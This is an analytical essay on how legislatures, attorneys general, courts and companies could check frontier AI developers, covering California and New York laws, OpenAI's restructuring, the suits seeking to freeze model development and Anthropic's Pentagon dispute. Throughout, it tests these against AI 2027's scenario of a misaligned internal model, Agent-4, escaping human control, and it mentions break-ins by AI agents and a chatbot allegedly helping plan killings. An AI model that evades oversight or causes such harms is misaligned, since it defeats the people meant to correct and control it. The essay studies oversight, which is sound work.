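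In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the system as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 was weakened considerably before it became law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813*, an early version would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits by presuming that they had taken reasonable care. This would have rewarded companies for submitting to an assessment. The final law's summary includes no such presumption. The state agency has until January 2028 to set up its part of the system, two years after SB 1047 would have required outside audits.

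New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul did not veto the bill, but she signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules modelled on SB 53. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

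Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring annual audits. The Illinois governor could have vetoed it too, though legislators there can override a veto with only three-fifths of each chamber. The audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety framework. But in AI 2027, a yearly audit could easily have missed Agent-4, which OpenBrain begins using in September 2027 and puts before the Oversight Committee in October.

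The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. That would be expensive for a company with many European customers, but it would probably not stop a company like OpenBrain from using an unreleased model for research in America.

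### Washington tries again

After losing the Senate vote, the administration looked for other ways to stop state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state rules.

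Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures was a statute. A president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, but he cannot repeal its laws, and a judge has to agree that federal law overrides them.

The White House has nevertheless had some success pressuring state politicians. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286 was "unfixable". The Republican-sponsored bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Florida's Senate passed an AI bill of rights championed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but it died in the state's House. The Hindustan Times reports that the House speaker sided with the Trump administration and wanted to leave regulation to the federal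 government. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

These cases don't prove that federal pressure was decisive, since state legislators may have had their own doubts. But a letter can be enough to stop a bill that needs support from politicians in the president's party.

In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

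Congress has considered a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, but hasn't passed one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and SB 315.

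The industry favours preemption, arguing that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules and that small companies would suffer most. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, replies that a fixed federal rule could leave states unable to deal with new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate that Keith (2026) described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

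The argument about small companies is much weaker for laws like SB 53, because most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those companies can afford lawyers in several states. A single standard might save them money, but they could already meet several states' requirements by following the strictest rules wherever the states' rules don't conflict.

### What voters changed

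In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month Trahan released a plan to change the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

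From January 2027, a federal law that simply removes strong state rules will need the agreement of a Democratic House, which is probably the election's clearest effect on AI policy so far. Passing a strict federal law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed one, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. The Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

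It is much less clear that people voted for this result. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That figure combines two issues, so it would include voters who cared only about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills. It also doesn't show which policies those voters wanted. In Florida's race for governor, the Democrat David Jolly promised a moratorium on the largest data centres, while the Republican Byron Donalds wanted local governments to decide. Supporters of either candidate could have given the pollster the same answer.

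The industry also tried to influence the elections. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a new political group called Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. The Democrats won so broadly that the result is weak evidence of whether this spending worked.

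Fiefia's own election is more suggestive. Four months after the White House attacked his bill, he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Local issues may have mattered more than AI, but opposing the administration on AI didn't stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

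Voters can also affect AI development by opposing data centres. A town or county can stop a particular building by refusing permission, but the developer can look elsewhere and needs only one willing place with enough power and water. Suppose a company considers 20 sites and each community has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99 per cent. This differs from passing a federal bill, which requires every veto player to agree.

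Local refusals would matter more if they spread to whole states, or if only a few places had enough electricity. They could then raise costs and delay new training runs. But they would not affect a model like Agent-4 that a company was already running in a data centre.

### Are legislatures too slow?

*AI 2027* assumes that Congress would be too slow to stop OpenBrain. Real laws on frontier models have taken one to five years from proposal to taking effect.

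| Law | First proposed | Legal force | Time taken | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Compulsory disclosure |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Compulsory disclosure |
| SB 813 | February 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months, plus up to a year to set up | Voluntary assessment |
| EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | Withdrawal from the European market |

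OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 29 months later in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after that, in September 2026. SB 53 took less time than either gap, while the RAISE Act and SB 813 took longer than the second. These comparisons slightly understate how slowly legislatures move relative to AI companies, because California's effort really began with SB 1047 in February 2024, and companies release improved versions of their models every few months.

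A legislature doesn't need to pass a new law for each model, though. SB 53 applies to any model above its computing threshold, including ones that nobody had designed when Newsom signed it. The EU's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them before passing it. Slow lawmaking is a serious problem mainly when a new danger requires a power that no official already has.

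Legislatures can also block measures much faster than they can create them. The Senate removed the moratorium 26 days after the Commerce Committee released its first text.

Congress would almost certainly fail to pass a law in the two months it has after the leak in *AI 2027*, but an attorney general with powers like those in SB 1047 could go to court within a week. Whether a legislature has decisive leverage in a crisis may therefore depend on which bills it passed years earlier and whether the governor signed them.

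## State attorneys general and courts: OpenAI's restructuring and the suits to freeze development

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask a judge to stop a dangerous frontier model. Without such a law, state attorneys general have had to use older charity and consumer protection laws. They have achieved the most with charity law, because OpenAI began as a charity.

### Why two states could hold up OpenAI

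OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose. Delaware law gives that role to the state attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

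California's attorney general has a similar role because OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets in the state. State law makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their property, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the terms, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

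Neither attorney general could simply forbid the restructuring, but each could ask a court to block it. A long case could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars even if it won, because SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion funding round, had reserved the right to invest far less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

In May 2025, OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It would still turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. Jennings says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, gave a similar account at the time, though he also credited civic leaders.

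### What OpenAI agreed to

In late October 2025 Jennings and Bonta each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the new plan. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit holds only about 26 per cent of OpenAI, as San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported, so its control depends on a special class of shares.

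The conditions that matter most for AI development concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, can demand extra safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

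The committee had held its main powers since September 2024, so the attorneys general mostly stopped the restructuring from weakening those powers. OpenAI must notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. The California agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

That approval right could matter more than the power to halt releases, because a release that needs approval can't go ahead while the committee is undecided. The right might also cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, but the agreement leaves the details to the contract.

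Senior OpenAI staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a move out of California. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. The outsiders in *AI 2027* have nothing comparable, though the agreement does not oblige OpenAI to mention a worrying model at the quarterly meetings.

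Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but his return within five days supports Weissman's point that formal control can mean little. The two boards may also overlap almost completely, because after a year only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the company's board. Most of the others could then be supervising themselves.

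Even so, this is good evidence against the insider premise, because two state officials who worked for neither OpenAI nor the federal government changed who would legally control a leading AI company. The California agreement has no end date, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's consent. But Jennings and Bonta used their leverage to protect a small committee's authority over AI models, and did not take any of that authority themselves. Their effect on the technology's future depends on whether the committee ever refuses something OpenAI badly wants.

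### Musk v. OpenAI

In November 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring. He argued partly that the two attorneys general had not approved the plan and might never do so. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial on his core claims. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) calls such relief "extraordinary and rarely granted", since it would give Musk what he wanted before a trial had tested his evidence. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, stressed that the refusal did not end Musk's challenge.

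According to a later filing by OpenAI (2026), the judge dismissed the claims Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. He could pursue only his own claims.

At the trial in spring 2026, Musk wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive more than $130 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Judge Gonzalez Rogers alone would have decided on these remedies in a second phase, but the case never reached it. On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and she adopted its finding.

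California law gave Elon Musk three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury found that he had missed these deadlines, so it never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

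The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a court would ever remove an AI company's chief executive, but better evidence that it matters who sues. Elon Musk, the world's richest man, spent two years in litigation and changed nothing about how OpenAI is run. California's attorney general would have had ten years to bring a claim about the same charity and would not have had to show a personal loss.

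### Three attempts to stop development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The ten counts included deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). At that stage the case was about an existing product, ChatGPT. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the main allegation, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings.

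On 28 September Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent, third-party safety guardrails and approval, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, require a warning at every login and stop the chatbot from using first-person language.

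Uthmeier relied as heavily on OpenAI's own calls for caution as on a series of break-ins by its agents. He argued in the motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry (FOX 13, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). As of 12 November, the judge had not ruled.

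Eight other states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Their central allegation is that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* (Nagle, 2026). *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times) reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. That article mentions no request for a temporary order, so the states may have to win at trial before getting the ban.

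Four nonprofits made the broadest request on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and breaching California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

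A private plaintiff can use that law only after losing money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI threatens. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Without that argument, the nonprofits' case could fail for lack of standing, as Musk's claims for the nonprofit did.

Naming five companies also answers OpenAI's objection to being singled out. It reduces the risk that a rival would overtake the company that stopped, though developers in China and elsewhere could continue.

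### A lawsuit against slowing down

Other plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow down is itself illegal. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the country. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that customers will get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

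US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers must first prove that an agreement existed, and several executives' praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. In Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers rejected a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had colluded against his company, partly because he had no direct evidence of a deal.

If the subscribers find such evidence, the companies can't count on safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the profession had defended as a way to prevent dangerous buildings. The Court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

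A company can still slow down alone, but if the subscribers are right, the heads of the leading laboratories would need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei acknowledged this problem in his essay and asked for a narrow waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A court order binding all the companies would avoid the problem, because each would be obeying a judge rather than relying on a private deal with its rivals. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself says AI could kill everyone, but he objects to profit-making companies controlling safety through private agreements.

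None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on its main request by mid-November 2026.

### What a plaintiff must show

A temporary injunction stops something before the trial, when the judge has seen only part of the evidence. In *Winter* (2008), a case about whales and the US Navy's sonar exercises, the Supreme Court set out four things that a plaintiff in federal court must establish:

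1. The plaintiff will probably win at trial.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm, which money paid later could not put right.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Federal courts in California apply these conditions on a sliding scale. A plaintiff who raises serious legal questions but does not show that she will probably win can still get an injunction if the balance of hardship is sharply in her favour. But she must always show that irreparable harm is likely. The same test applies when a company sues the government, as Anthropic did in 2026.

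Gonzalez Rogers's refusal is an example. Musk's company xAI claimed that OpenAI had told investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors. Its evidence was mainly newspaper articles, which she gave little weight because they were hearsay, and Altman denied the claim in a sworn declaration. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, which made it hard to argue that it was suffering irreparable harm.

Plaintiffs who want to stop AI development have better evidence, because hearsay rules generally let them use a defendant's own statements. Altman told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, had joined OpenAI's board by the time of Florida's motion. WPTV quotes his view that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable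 level, which is much of the plaintiff's case.

State courts also use somewhat easier tests for granting an injunction before trial. A California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Uthmeier argues that Florida need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, because its consumer protection law expressly authorises injunctions.

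This would help him less than it seems, because he must still show that developing a new model is probably illegal. If OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, the natural remedy is an order to stop misleading them. A freeze on research instead addresses harm that future models might cause. Public nuisance law fits that harm better, but some courts have been wary of stretching it. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

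### The obstacles

The plaintiffs can point to real break-ins by AI agents, but a judge could deal with those through a narrower order, such as one to keep test systems off the internet. A complete freeze makes more sense as protection against the worst harm they fear, a permanent loss of control, which has never happened. Yet *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible. If an expert convinced the judge that continued development had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, most people would think that an overwhelming reason to stop, but a 10 per cent chance is not "likely" in ordinary English. The judge could treat exposure to the risk as a harm in itself, but that would be a bold step for a trial court.

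Free speech is a problem for parts of Florida's motion. An order barring ChatGPT from using the word "I" dictates what it can say, and OpenAI could argue that the Constitution protects the chatbot's answers. The law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. An order to stop training models is easier to defend because it does not target any message, although companies could argue that writing software is a form of expression. By asking for both orders in one motion, Uthmeier has given OpenAI more grounds for appeal.

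OpenAI moved Florida's suit from state to federal court, arguing that the state's claims depended on a federal children's privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida called the move an attempt to delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September the judge sent the case back, finding that she had no jurisdiction and that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

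That ruling decided only which court should hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal law overrides Florida's claims. That argument is fairly weak as long as Congress has passed no law on frontier models. It would be stronger if Congress enacted something like the FRONTIER Act.

Florida also has to explain why its consumer law should govern research in other states. States can affect business elsewhere to some extent by regulating what companies sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the farms were in other states. By analogy, Florida's safest request would be to keep unapproved new models off the Florida market. But OpenAI could still train models and use them internally, as it could if the EU withdrew a model from its market. Jurisdiction over research is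 less of a problem for the nonprofits because four of the five companies they sued have their headquarters in California.

Enforcement might be the hardest part. An injunction has to describe what it forbids clearly enough for the company to know when it is in violation. OpenAI changes its models constantly, so a judge would have to decide when a change produces a new one. The eight states' wording would be even harder to apply, since there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. The judge could appoint an expert to inspect the company's computers and could impose growing daily fines for disobedience. But the expert would need access to secret research and the skill to spot a hidden training run.

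The nonprofits would also need money for a bond, which California generally requires from a private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction. The bond compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze cost each of the five companies $10 million a day, their losses over six months would total about $9 billion. No advocacy group could guarantee that amount, and even a far smaller bond could end the attempt. A judge can excuse the state of Florida from posting a bond.

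In California, an order to stop doing something usually stays in force during an appeal, while an order to do something is usually suspended. OpenAI might therefore have to obey an order to stop training while it appealed, but could postpone complying with an order to hire outside evaluators.

### Could a court act in time?

Courts can act within days when the request is small. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to cut off her ex-boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. He had allegedly used it to generate dozens of fake psychological reports about her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). The *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) was dated Friday 10 April, and on Monday the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account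 of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

The order affected one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, so it had almost no effect on the company. Uthmeier could similarly argue that his order would have little effect, since OpenAI says it has paused training anyway. But OpenAI intends to decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and his order would give that decision to someone else.

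The table shows how much algorithmic progress OpenBrain would make during some real legal delays, at its fictional rate of a year's progress per week.

| Request or review | Time taken | Progress at *AI 2027*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe's request to block an account | 3 days | 5 months |
| Florida's motion, still undecided on 12 November 2026 | 45 days | 6.4 years |
| Musk's request to block the restructuring | 95 days | 14 years |
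| Delaware's review of the restructuring | 384 days | 55 years |

Even if AI tools had already doubled the speed of research, a 45-day wait would bring about three months' worth of progress at the ordinary rate, so a Florida judge who ruled in November 2026 would be dealing with much the same technology that Uthmeier described in September. So far, the plaintiffs have had more difficulty with the strength of their legal claims than with speed.

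Even in *AI 2027*, a ruling 45 days after the committee's vote could come in time, about two weeks before humans probably lost any chance of control. The evidence would be badly out of date, but an order covering every new model would still apply to Agent-4's successor. But the plaintiff would already need to have the case in the right court. In Florida, the two sides spent two months, from 10 July to early September, waiting for a judge to decide which court that was.

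## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company, the executive and a judge

Unlike Florida, which has asked a judge to restrain an AI company, Anthropic asked judges in March 2026 to restrain the federal government. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

### Two forbidden uses

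US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon had accepted both bans when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

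That autumn the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he wrote that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

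The bans were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a copy the Pentagon had already installed.

### An ultimatum with two threats

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans.

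Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Lin later pointed out that this would have barred a company that used Claude in its customer service chatbot from being a defence contractor.

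The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 9 March it challenged one designation, along with the wider bans, in Lin's court in San Francisco. It challenged the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

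### Two courts, two answers

Lin granted a temporary injunction on 26 March and required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stopped the government from enforcing Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation before her, but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else. Her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, describes the limits on military AI as a public policy question that was not hers to answer. She was deciding whether the government had broken the law by doing more than changing suppliers. She thought it probably had, by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

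The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and they agreed to hear the case quickly. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI purchases during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

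The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2011 defence authorisation act | 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might disrupt or manipulate one |
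| Does motive matter? | Yes, and nothing suggested that Anthropic planned sabotage | No, only what Anthropic does |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting its terms |
| Result | Designation, boycott and government-wide ban unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work lawful |

Lin also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted and had skipped steps Congress required, such as explaining why milder measures would not work. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott.

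Lin's weakest argument is that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security. But a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a military that depends on an unreliable supplier has more reason to worry. That reasoning does not justify the boycott, which covered trade unrelated to the military.

The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. That fear is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not interfere with an installed copy, because the company could still train refusals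 into the next model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports her view that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far. A supplier that openly states what its product won't do is very different from one that tampers with it, because the Pentagon can plan around stated limits. The majority answered that a refusal at the wrong moment does the same damage either way.

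According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open on 16 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their other work.

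### Who could change the outcome

Amodei had a real choice, but refusing was expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. He refused anyway, and Anthropic never agreed to the two uses.

It is much less clear that Amodei changed what the military can do with AI. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was right, his refusal mostly changed which company's model the military would use. But if the safeguards are real, some of the limits he wanted may still apply to the military's use of OpenAI's model.

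Hegseth therefore got much of his leverage from Anthropic's rivals, but they could not replace the company immediately. DW reports that before the dispute Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, which helps explain the six-month phase-out. If a government needed six months to replace its main AI supplier, the threat would be of little use in a two-month crisis like the one in *AI 2027*.

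Seventeen days after the lawsuit was filed, Lin blocked the measures that threatened Anthropic most. She was neither a company executive nor an official in the administration, and her intervention has held since March. This is fairly strong evidence against the insider premise. But part of the recovery may have had other causes, since the injunction allowed agencies to use Anthropic's models but did not give them a reason to. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it to government partners. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House. News reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already deploying Mythos.

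The D.C. Circuit's most important decision may have been its refusal to intervene in April. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Claude, and in September it said it had finished. A win on 25 September would have left Anthropic trying to get back into a department that had already replaced it.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a promise to stay within the law already rules out whatever Congress has banned. The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. As an example, Michael said that at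 a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Commanders would not want an operation to depend on that call being answered.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that a company can decline to sell its product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. This is a familiar position for a manufacturer, and it fits autonomous weapons well. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but less about the consequences of a failure in battle.

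It fits surveillance less well, because that objection was partly about what the law ought to allow. If existing law doesn't anticipate AI, Congress should change it, and in the meantime Anthropic was filling the gap with its own judgement. But companies are normally free to turn down lawful work they find wrong. And when a surveillance programme is secret, the executive's lawyers are usually the first to decide what counts as lawful, and courts and voters may not hear about it for years.

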